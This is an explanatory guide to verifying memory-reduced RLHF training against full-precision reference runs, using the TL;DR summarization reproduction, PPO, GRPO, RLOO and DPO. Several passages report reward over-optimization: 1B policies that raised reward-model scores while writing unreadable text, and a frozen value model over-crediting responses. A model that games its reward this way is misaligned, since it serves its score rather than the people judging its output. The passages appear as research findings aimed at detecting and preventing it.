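# Checking a memory-reduced RLHF setup against full-precision reference runs

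## How memory is saved in RLHF, and what a check has to show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good response but people can pick the better of two. It needs a lot of GPU memory because its standard algorithm holds four language models at once and trains two of them. Researchers with a single GPU therefore save memory by training small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, storing numbers in fewer bits, or leaving out one of the models. An experiment that does this is a memory-reduced run. Researchers usually conclude from such a run that one training method beats another. A check has to show whether they would reach the same conclusion from a reference run, which is the same experiment with every parameter trained, no quantization, and a 32-bit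 master copy of the weights.

### The pipeline and the four models

RLHF typically has three stages, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes in its open reproduction of an OpenAI summarization experiment. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on human-written responses. They then collect human preferences between pairs of responses and train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

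A model that maximized the score alone could drift into text that the reward model rates highly and people dislike. A frozen copy of the supervised model, the starting policy, serves as an anchor against this. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximize is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where r is the reward model's score, π_θ is the policy (the model in training), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. For a single response, the usual estimate of the divergence is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues use β = 0.05, so a response with a score of 2.0 whose log-probability has risen by 10 since the start earns 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

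Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this stage, adds a fourth model. The value model predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the reward still to come. Comparing that prediction with what the response went on to earn gives the token's advantage A, which is positive if the token turned out better than expected. PPO generates a batch of responses, then takes several gradient steps on it, and at each step it tracks how much the probability of each token has changed:

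$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \text{maximize } \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Lambert works through the cases in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The ratio is 1 at the first gradient step because the two policies are still the same model. With ε = 0.2, the value Huang and colleagues use, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In all other cases, the token still receives gradient. If a token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, so PPO leaves it alone if the advantage is positive but still pushes it down if the advantage is negative. Clipping makes PPO sensitive to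 small errors in log-probabilities, because an error can move a ratio past a clipping threshold and remove the token's gradient.

Three other methods appear often in comparisons with PPO. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling, to raise the probability of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the starting policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. It samples several responses to each prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also drops the value model, and subtracts the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward.

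### Where the memory goes

The usual byte count comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*. It assumes mixed precision, in which the GPU multiplies 16-bit numbers while the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights. With the Adam optimizer, each trained parameter occupies 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for Adam's two running averages (its "moments"), 16 bytes in all. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes of its weight. PPO trains the policy and the value model and freezes the other two, so if all four have P parameters the model state comes to

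$$2 \times 16P + 2 \times 2P = 36P \text{ bytes}$$

This is 36 GB at 1 billion parameters and about 248 GB at 6.9 billion, the smallest and largest sizes in Huang and colleagues' study. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model training anatomy* gives 18 bytes per trained parameter, two more than the ZeRO count. 32-bit gradients would account for the difference. With 18 bytes per trained parameter, PPO needs 40 GB at the smallest size and 276 GB at the largest.

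Activations, the intermediate results that the GPU keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients, also take up memory, and can take more than the model state. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with sequences of about a thousand tokens and a batch of 32, against 24 GB of model state. Temporary buffers take several more gigabytes. In extreme cases, they saw training run out of memory with over 30% of it still free, because no single free block was large enough.

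A 1B reference run may therefore fit on one 80 GB GPU, with about 44 GB left for activations and everything else, if the researcher keeps the batches on the GPU small. This makes direct checking feasible on a modest budget. At 6.9B, the model state alone fills three such GPUs and part of a fourth. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100s, and at 6.9B they still moved the starting policy and the reward model to CPU memory.

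### Savings that leave the intended update alone

Some memory-saving methods change where or when a computation happens but not its result, apart from rounding. With gradient checkpointing, for example, the GPU discards most activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' example, this reduces activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by 33%.

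Gradient accumulation processes a large batch in small pieces and adds up the gradients before the optimizer takes a step. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used it to give methods with different memory needs the same total batch size. Accumulation matches the full-batch gradient only if the normalization is correct. Suppose one piece holds 10 tokens with a mean gradient of 1 and another holds 30 tokens with a mean gradient of 2. The mean over all 40 tokens is 1.75, but code that averages the two means gets 1.5, because it gives each token in the shorter piece three times the weight of a token in the longer one. The same error can occur when PPO rescales advantages by a batch mean and standard deviation, since a piece of the batch has a different mean from the whole.

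Offloading moves data to CPU memory. In the version that *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes, the CPU holds the 32-bit weights and performs the Adam update, and the GPU keeps only 16-bit copies. Offloading slows the run but doesn't change the update rule. A reference run can use all of these techniques.

### Savings that change the update

An adapter restricts what training can do to the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, the researcher freezes a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns and trains two thin matrices beside it:

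$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. Training normally begins with B at zero, so the adapted model starts identical to the frozen one. The adapter has (m + n)r parameters, compared with mn in W. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and r = 16, that is about 66,000 instead of 4.2 million. Only the adapter needs gradients, master weights and Adam moments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a drop in memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB for GPT-3, and 350 GB is what 175 billion frozen weights occupy at two bytes each. However, the total change to each matrix can have rank at most r, whereas full training can change it in any direction.

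Adapters save memory in PPO in a second way. Santacroce and colleagues point out that switching off the policy's adapter gives back the starting policy, so one set of frozen weights can serve for both. The value model and the reward model can share weights in the same way if the value model began as a copy of the reward model.

Quantization stores numbers, or computes with them, in 8 bits or fewer. For example, a 4-bit scheme with the integers from −7 to 7 and a step of 0.1 stores the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.03 as 7, −3, 1 and 0. The model then computes with 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, so the smallest weight is lost. The largest weight in the group sets the step, so adding an outlier of 7.0 would raise the step to 1.0 and round three of the original four weights to zero.

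Storing the weights themselves in 16 bits, with no master copy, saves 4 bytes per trained parameter but can lose RLHF's small updates. Huang and colleagues train with a learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far Adam moves a weight in one step. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in the common bfloat16 format are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding erases the step and leaves the weight unchanged. Another way to save memory is to change the optimizer. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) replaces Adam with plain gradient descent, which needs no moments, and measures 15.7 GB less peak memory on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The simpler optimizer did not hurt performance in those experiments, but it explicitly changes how the weights are updated.

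Dropping the value model removes 16 of PPO's 36 bytes per parameter, or 44%. This agrees with *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes GRPO's saving over PPO as close to half the run's memory. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that RLOO used 50–70% less memory than PPO. The saving beyond 44% presumably comes from the activations and buffers needed to train a second model. Dropping the value model also changes the learning signal, because a value model lets PPO assign a different advantage to each token, while GRPO and RLOO in their usual form give every token in a response the same one (Lambert). A study of reward models that uses GRPO because PPO would not fit in memory therefore needs to check this change as it would any other memory saving. If the study compares PPO with GRPO, the change is the treatment under test.

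The table applies the byte count to these arrangements, with adapters that add 1% to the parameters of each model they train.

| Arrangement | Bytes per parameter | Model state at 1B | Model state at 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all parameters trained | 36 | 36 GB | 248 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO, all parameters trained | 20 | 20 GB | 138 GB |
| DPO, all parameters trained | 18 | 18 GB | 124 GB |
| PPO with adapters, four separate models | 8.3 | 8.3 GB | 57 GB |
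| PPO with adapters, two shared sets of frozen weights | 4.3 | 4.3 GB | 30 GB |

Measurements agree with parts of this byte count. Santacroce and colleagues report that PPO with adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama used 68 GB in total, including 53 GB for the models, which is close to the 56 GB that four 16-bit copies would take. Their figure for full PPO, about 220 GB, is weaker evidence because they scaled it up from other measurements, having judged the run too expensive to perform. Only 112 GB of that estimate is for the models, less than half of what the byte count gives, though sharding across GPUs might explain the gap. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Freezing the value model of a 4-billion-parameter system spread over eight GPUs should save 7.0 GB on each, and the measured saving was 9.4 GB, with activations accounting for the remainder.

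### What it means for a conclusion to survive

Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's summary to the human-written one. A configuration is one combination of trainable parameters, number formats, model size and budget. The method effect is the score difference between two methods within one configuration. The numbers in this example are invented.

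| Configuration | Method A | Method B | Method effect (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 55% | +5 points |
| Memory-reduced, adapters | 52% | 47% | +5 points |
| Memory-reduced, adapters and quantization | 60% | 62% | −2 points |

Adapters alone lower both methods' scores by eight points, which leaves the difference between A and B unchanged, but a researcher who looked only at A's score would reject the setup. Adding quantization brings A back to exactly 60% but reverses which method scores higher, so a researcher who reproduced only A would trust a setup that gives the wrong comparison. Matching a published score therefore doesn't show that a setup preserves the method effect, the difference between A and B. Showing that requires running both methods in both the reference and memory-reduced configurations. The interaction, which is the difference between the two configurations'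 method effects, must be near zero. It is 0 for adapters alone and −7 points with quantization added.

In the weakest sense, a memory-reduced setup preserves the conclusion if the method effect keeps its sign. With two methods, this also preserves their ranking. With more, it may not, because A and B can both still beat the baseline but swap places with each other. Rankings do change between configurations. Santacroce and colleagues compared PPO with adapters to Hydra-PPO, their variant that puts all four roles on one set of frozen weights. On the two datasets they used for both model sizes, Hydra-PPO's average win rate was about 3.7 points higher with the 7B Llama model and about 4.3 points lower with the 1.3B OPT model. The cause is unclear because their tables give no spread across seeds and the models differ in family as well as size. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to assume that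 a ranking checked at 1B holds at 7B.

A stricter claim is that the effect keeps its size. This matters when judging whether a method is worth its compute, since a gain of five points may justify twice the compute where a gain of one would not. An even stricter claim is that every method keeps its absolute score. Exact equality of all scores would guarantee equal effects, but a tolerance weakens the guarantee. If each score may move by 1.5 points, the difference between two methods may move by 3, enough to turn +2 into −1. The choice of score also matters. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs reached a higher R, KL penalty included, than their other runs, but won less than 20% of comparisons with the human summaries. This is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score rises while independently judged quality falls. A check that compared only rewards would have ranked those two runs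 first.

The hardest claim to establish is that training behaves the same way throughout, with similar curves for reward, KL, response length and entropy (the spread of the policy's choices at each token). Equal final scores are not enough to show this. *Unlocking the Critic* compares ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker supplies the reward, with a less resource-intensive version in which a frozen value model supplies it. Both reached the same final accuracy on held-out problems. Over the same 300 steps, however, entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.25 under ordinary PPO and to about 0.21 in the frozen-model runs. The share of training problems solved rose by 3.6 points under ordinary PPO and by only one or two points in the frozen-model runs. By the end, the frozen model also marked about five percentage points more responses correct than the checker did, up from one point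 or less at the start. Someone studying over-optimization would have drawn different conclusions from the two setups.

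## Reproducing the published TL;DR summarization result

When a memory-reduced run gives an unexpected result, the cause may be the memory saving or an ordinary bug. Researchers can remove many of the bugs beforehand by reproducing a published result without the savings. For RLHF, a convenient target is TL;DR summarization, in which a model reads a Reddit post and writes a summary of a sentence or two. The summaries are about 50 tokens at most, so sampling a million of them is practical. The posts and the human preferences are public. Huang and colleagues also released their trained models and training logs for each of the three stages, at three model sizes with four random seeds, which makes 36 checkpoints to compare against.

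### Origin and present use

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set up the task at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169 with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Labelers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Training their 6.7B model with RL took about 320 GPU-days.

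Stiennon and colleagues also found that 32-bit weights improved their RL results, so they used them for every RL run, though they don't report the size of the gain. They had trained their supervised summarization models with 16-bit weights, and estimated that 32-bit weights would have lowered the supervised loss by less than a 20% increase in model size would. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that RL on this task can be sensitive to reduced weight precision, one of the memory savings under test.

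Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. Their 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. They trained every parameter in bfloat16 mixed precision on machines with eight H100 GPUs, so their runs can serve as references. They also used a single learning rate throughout instead of searching for one as the original did, which leaves fewer settings to guess when reproducing their work.

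Recent papers still use the task, so a researcher who gets it working can compare against current results as well as old ones. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to test a defence against over-optimization with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) and *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) use it to compare new methods with PPO at 2.8B, and *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses both 2.8B and 6.9B models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from existing 2.8B supervised and reward models and keeps the learning rate and the million sampled responses from Huang and colleagues' recipe.

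### Settings and targets at each stage

All three stages of Huang and colleagues' recipe use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.000003. The step counts in the table follow from the other figures.

| Stage | Data | Batch size | Optimizer steps | Learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 116,722 human-written summaries, one pass | 128 | about 912 | cosine |
| Reward model | 92,858 preference pairs, one pass | 64 | about 1,451 | cosine |
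| PPO | 1,000,000 sampled responses | 512 | 1,953 batches, about 7,800 steps | linear |

PPO takes four gradient steps on each batch. It samples at a temperature of 0.7 and uses a KL coefficient of 0.05.

The supervised model is checked by its ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one. Huang and colleagues report that this score rises with model size. ROUGE implementations differ in details such as how they split words, so the safest target is the released supervised model's score, measured with the same script and validation posts as the copy's.

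The most precise target is the reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two summaries a labeler preferred. On the validation pairs, it was 0.628 ± 0.002 at 1B, 0.669 ± 0.003 at 2.8B and 0.689 ± 0.004 at 6.9B (± one standard deviation over four seeds). Labelers in the original study agreed with each other only 72% of the time on their training comparisons, so the largest model has little room to improve. A 1B reproduction that scores 0.60 is 14 standard deviations below the target and almost certainly has a fault.

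The fault may lie in the evaluation rather than the training. Labelers compared the validation pairs in numbered batches, and the 1B model's accuracy ranges from 0.508 on batch 11, no better than guessing, to 0.771 on batch 13. The validation summaries also come from a far wider mix of models than the training summaries, with 241 source pairings compared to 47. A reproduction that skips some batches or discards long summaries can therefore miss the target even if its reward model is good. Comparing accuracy batch by batch would reveal this.

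For PPO, a researcher should check the reward model's score, the KL from the starting policy, the summary length and the win rate together. Huang and colleagues report that their best 6.9B model had a win rate of nearly 80% against the human-written summaries, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They show most of the other PPO results as curves, and the public logs record the training run for each seed.

KL is a good test of whether the penalty works as intended, because it responds strongly to the coefficient. When Stiennon and colleagues trained 1.3B policies against one reward model, KL was 3.8 with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05, so halving the coefficient multiplied KL by five. Their final 2020 policies, also trained with a coefficient of 0.05, had a KL of 18.0 for 1.3B and 14.0 for 6.7B. These values are only a rough guide for Pythia, because the models and learning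 rates were different. An easy mistake when implementing the penalty is to average the per-token log-probability differences over a response instead of summing them, which makes the penalty 30 times too weak for a 30-token summary.

Judges tend to prefer longer summaries, within the limit the task allows, so a copy that writes longer summaries than the released model could match its win rate while being worse at summarizing. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between their 6.7B RL and supervised models to length. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's and that the win rate rose with length, although PPO still won more often when they compared summaries of similar length.

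The two studies use different posts in the PPO stage. Huang and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 posts from the supervised stage, so they passed over those posts about 8.6 times. But the appendix to the 2020 paper describes a larger set of 287,790 posts for RL, with about 5% held out. A million responses would cover the larger set fewer than four times. A researcher who wants to match the released Pythia models should use the smaller set.

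### Details that can break a copy

Several of the likely faults involve the end token, which the model produces to finish a response. Many training scripts also use this token as padding, to bring every sequence in a batch to the same length. The supervised loss excludes padding, so in these scripts it also excludes the end token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token and report that their final models always end their summaries.

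The end token also determines where to read the reward. A reward model produces a number at every position, but its training loss uses only the one at the end token, so the others are meaningless. In one example from the 1B reward model, the last three positions have values of −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and the reward is 0.65. Reading one position too early would give 0.24, and reading two positions too early would give a good summary a bad score of −1.83. The code finds the end token by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one. During PPO the prompt has padding on its left, so the search must begin after the prompt.

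Some responses reach the length limit without an end token and so have no valid reward. Huang and colleagues give each of them a fixed score of −1, which pushes the policy towards summaries that finish within 53 Pythia tokens, equivalent to the original limit of 48. A reproduction also needs the same limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* cuts responses off at 50 tokens, which would truncate the longest human-written summaries.

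A fixed score of −1 penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher. Huang and colleagues therefore shift the reward model's output so that the human-written summaries average zero. Without this shift, if finished summaries typically scored around −4, an unfinished one would earn about three points more, and PPO would train the model not to stop.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must be disabled. Otherwise, two passes over the same response give different log-probabilities, so PPO's ratio differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL estimate includes noise unrelated to drift.

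The value model should start as a copy of the reward model, so that it can already partly estimate summary quality when training begins, which improves the early gradients. Stiennon and colleagues also kept its weights separate from the policy's, because updates to a shared value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. This matters for memory-reduced setups that use one set of weights for both the policy and the value function.

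Huang and colleagues tested reward normalization, which is optional. Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but the difference in win rate largely disappeared when they compared summaries of equal length. If a reproduction produces short summaries and scores a little low, this setting is worth checking before looking for a deeper problem.

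### Finding the faulty stage

A low final win rate could come from an error at any stage, because errors carry over from one stage to the next. The released checkpoints make it possible to test each stage separately.

The researcher checks the evaluation first because it needs no training. They generate summaries with the released PPO model and score them with the local code. If the summaries look sensible but score badly, the fault is in the scoring. If they are garbled or never end, the fault is in how the code formats prompts or generates text. The released reward model should reach an accuracy of about 0.628 on the validation pairs at 1B, which tests the tokenization, the padding and the position of the reward together.

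After that, the researcher runs PPO with released models in place of the local ones:

| Supervised model | Reward model | If this run falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Released | Look for the fault in the PPO code or settings |
| Local | Released | Look for it in supervised fine-tuning |
| Released | Local | Look for it in reward-model training |

The second and third rows are informative only once the first one works. It is also best to use supervised and reward models with the same seed, since a reward model is initialized as a copy of a supervised model.

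Suppose PPO reaches a 60% win rate with both released models, 59% after swapping in the local supervised model, and 41% after swapping in the local reward model instead. The PPO code is then sound, and either the local reward model is at fault or the local and released models use different formatting conventions. For example, if the local models put no space before the summary and the released models expect one, each set may work well on its own but fail when mixed. A failed mixed run is therefore a reason to check the formatting before retraining a model.

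Many PPO faults show up in the first batch. The policy is still identical to the starting policy, so the KL should be zero apart from rounding, the ratio should be 1, and the mean score should equal the reward model's mean score on the supervised model's summaries. The share of responses that contain an end token should match the released run's. A researcher can check all of this in minutes and save the million-response runs for faults that only appear later.

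### The benchmark in Hugging Face's TRL library

The PPO code in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for this kind of training, follows Huang and colleagues' recipe. Hugging Face's documentation page *PPO Trainer* includes a TL;DR benchmark that substitutes checkpoints in the way just described, loading the released 1B supervised and reward models and training only the PPO stage. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the trained model won 64.7% of comparisons and the supervised model won 33.0%. The trainer also accepts an adapter configuration, so the same script can produce both a reference run and a memory-reduced one.

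The published command runs a different experiment on a single GPU because its batch size depends on the number of GPUs. It processes 16 responses at a time on each GPU and accumulates gradients over four passes, which makes a batch of 64 on one GPU and 512 on eight. On one GPU, a million responses therefore make 15,625 batches instead of 1,953, with about eight times as many updates at the same learning rate. Setting the accumulation to 32 passes restores the batch of 512.

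One smaller difference is that TRL subtracts a penalty from the score of an unfinished response, while Huang and colleagues replace the score with −1. With the benchmark's penalty of 1.0, an unfinished summary that the reward model scores at 3.0 still gets a reward of 2.0 in TRL, so TRL may do less to discourage long, unfinished text.

The other difference is in the optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of its typical size plus a small constant ε. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001, while the benchmark command uses TRL's default of 0.00000001. This difference can matter because the gradients of a large model are also very small. If the gradient of a 1B model has a total length of 1, a typical entry is about 0.00003. The larger ε then shortens each step by about a quarter, and the smaller one has almost no effect. TRL's benchmark succeeded with its own settings,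 so neither choice is wrong, but a researcher should use the same value in the reference and memory-reduced runs.

PPO's status in the library has also changed. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, listed trainers for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, RLOO and GRPO as stable, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Hugging Face's *TRL* overview page marks PPO as experimental, which means the developers don't promise to keep its interface unchanged. The stable release had since reached version 1.10.0, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. A project that compares runs made months apart should therefore pin the exact version at the start, or a change in the PPO code could be mistaken for an effect of quantization.

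### Two failed runs at 1B

A researcher with one GPU would naturally choose a 1B model, since its full PPO state takes 36 GB. Huang and colleagues' two over-optimized runs, apparently half of the four seeds, were also this size. They earned more reward than the other runs but won less than 20% of comparisons. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, and the policy had begun to run whole sentences together without spaces.

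The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. With a coefficient of 0.05, a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, while a KL of 18 subtracts 0.9. To beat a run at 18, the policy at 85 needed a reward-model score more than 3.35 points higher, and it achieved that with text that no person would want to read. The same thing happened in a deliberate test in the 2020 study. As Stiennon and colleagues optimized harder against an earlier reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better and then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

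A weak reward model probably caused the 1B failures. The 1B reward model is the least accurate of the three against human labels, and it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. The jump between 1B and 2.8B is oddly large, since accuracy against human labels rises by only four points, and it may partly reflect how GPT-3.5 was used as a judge. Ono and colleagues assume that a reward model does the most harm when it gets the sign of an advantage wrong, because the update then makes a bad response more likely instead of less. Their method gives less weight to responses whose sign would flip with a small change in the reward model, and it raised win rates in most of their tests. Their explanation fits the 1B failures, although nobody seems to have tested it on those two runs.

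Because of these failures, a single 1B run is a poor test of a memory-saving method. If about half of all reference runs fail, a memory-reduced run can either fail or succeed and still be consistent with the reference. An adapter could even appear to help, because it limits how the policy can change and might keep it from drifting as far as 85. The memory-reduced run would then beat the reference run, which would be a serious distortion for a researcher studying over-optimization.

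The 1B size is still useful for finding bugs, and TRL's benchmark shows that it can work, but 2.8B is the better size for the comparison if the researcher can run it. Huang and colleagues describe over-optimization only at 1B, and much of the recent work on the task uses 2.8B. PPO's model state at 2.8B takes about 101 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU, but 67 GB of this is master weights and Adam moments, which can be moved to CPU memory without changing the update. Moving them leaves about 34 GB plus activations on the GPU but slows the run. A researcher who has to stay at 1B should run several seeds and report KL and a sample of the text for every run, including failures.

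### Why win rates do not carry from one judge to another

A model's win rate can be checked against a published number only if both come from the same judge, and published results on TL;DR use many different judges. The figures below are all win rates against the human-written summaries.

| Starting model | Judge | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, released checkpoint | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 40.1% (RLOO) |
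| Pythia 1B, released checkpoint | GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 64.7% (PPO) |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained separately | GPT-4 | 48.5% | 57.3% (PPO) |

The first row comes from Hugging Face's 2024 post introducing its RLOO trainer, the second from TRL's PPO page, and the third from *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*. The first two rows appear to start from the same supervised model, but its win rate differs by nearly 12 points between them. The difference in judges is the obvious reason, though the prompt and the choice of posts may also have contributed.

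The two 1B results in the table are not enough to distinguish a real advantage for PPO over RLOO from the effect of a more lenient judge. PPO scores almost 25 points higher. Subtracting the supervised model's score leaves gains of 31.7 points for PPO and 18.8 for RLOO, but a more lenient judge could widen the differences between models as well as raise every score.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* scores each method against the supervised model with two judges, GPT-4 and a smaller reward model called DeBERTa. At 2.8B, PPO scores 65.8% under DeBERTa and ReMax, a method with no value model, scores 62.7%, but under GPT-4 ReMax leads by 71.2% to 70.4%. With the 7B Llama 2 model, ReMax leads by six points under DeBERTa and PPO leads by half a point under GPT-4. The GPT-4 gaps are small enough to be noise,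 so the safer reading is that the two methods differ by several points under DeBERTa and hardly at all under GPT-4.

The same paper shows why a judge shouldn't have been used in training. Its method, XRLHF, uses the DeBERTa model to pick out unsatisfactory responses for correction. On Llama 2, adding XRLHF to PPO raises the win rate by 11.6 points when DeBERTa is the judge and by 4.1 points when GPT-4 is, although for ReMax on Llama 2 the GPT-4 gain is larger. A researcher who had only the DeBERTa scores couldn't rule out that the policy had learned to produce responses that DeBERTa scores highly.

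The remedy is to rescore the released checkpoints with the same judge used for the local models. The researcher generates summaries of the same posts with both sets of models and has the judge compare each summary with the human-written one, using the same prompt throughout. Huang and colleagues randomize the order of the two summaries because language models often favour whichever comes first or second. If the released PPO model wins 52% under the new judge and the local one wins 51%, the reproduction has succeeded, even if the published figure was 65%. If a provider later withdraws the judge, the researcher can rescore the saved summaries with another.

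*Beyond RLHF* evaluates each model on 600 test samples, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at a win rate near 50%. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.9 points if their errors are independent, and usually less if both summarize the same posts. A two-point gap could therefore be sampling error and is no reason to look for a bug, though a ten-point gap is large enough to justify looking for one.

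### What a match leaves untested

A researcher who reproduces this result has a PPO implementation that works on one narrow task. More than half of the training posts come from a single forum about relationships, and summaries have at most 53 tokens. Errors in log-probabilities add up over the length of a response, so a memory saving that is harmless here could still cause problems with answers of a thousand tokens.

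Reproducing PPO also does not test DPO, the method that the researcher wants to compare with it. DPO has no sampling stage and no value model, so most of the faults described above could not affect it, while others could affect it alone. The publications also don't provide an agreed difference between the two methods to aim for. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models at all three sizes and found that they had lower preference accuracy than their reward models, but did not compare their win rates with PPO's. Hugging Face's RLOO post reports that RLOO performs about as well as PPO and consistently better than DPO, which would put PPO above DPO. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, DPO beats PPO by 61.2% to 57.3%. Matching every published PPO number would therefore not show the researcher which method a sound setup should favour.

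## Numerical checks before training

Some faults in a memory-reduced setup show up within minutes, before any training. RL code usually computes the probability of each response twice, once when generating the response and again when training on it. Until the weights change, the two computations should agree. If they don't, PPO's ratio does not start at 1, and clipping can remove the gradient from tokens whose probability has not changed.

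### Three number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that places it within that scale. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 66,000 |
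| bf16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Fp16 has a narrow range, so very small gradients round to zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor, which enlarges every gradient, and dividing the gradients by the same factor before the update. Bf16 has the same range as fp32 and doesn't need loss scaling, which is why it became the usual choice for training language models.

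The format has little effect on how well a finished model performs. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, where it scored 50.4% in bf16, 50.6% in fp16 and 51.5% in fp32. Rounding causes trouble in RL because two programs have to produce the same number. Most setups generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and train with different code. The two programs perform the same additions in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In bf16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. *RLAX* (2025), which describes an RL system for Google's TPU chips, traces ratios that differ from 1 to this effect. Its generating and training programs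 divided the work differently across chips and grouped operations differently within each chip.

### The ratio test

To run the test, a researcher generates a few hundred responses, saves the log-probability that the generating code gave each token, and scores the same tokens with the training code. For every token, the ratio

$$\rho_t = \exp\left[\log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

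should be 1, because both programs hold the same weights.

Hugging Face published an early example of such a check in 2024, when it introduced its RLOO trainer. For two short responses, the standard deviation of the token ratios was about 0.000007 in fp32, 0.004 in fp16 and 0.051 in bf16. In training, clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of the batch under PPO but from 20–40% under RLOO. Taking more gradient steps on each batch barely changed the percentage clipped under RLOO, which suggests that rounding, rather than real changes in the policy, caused the clipping.

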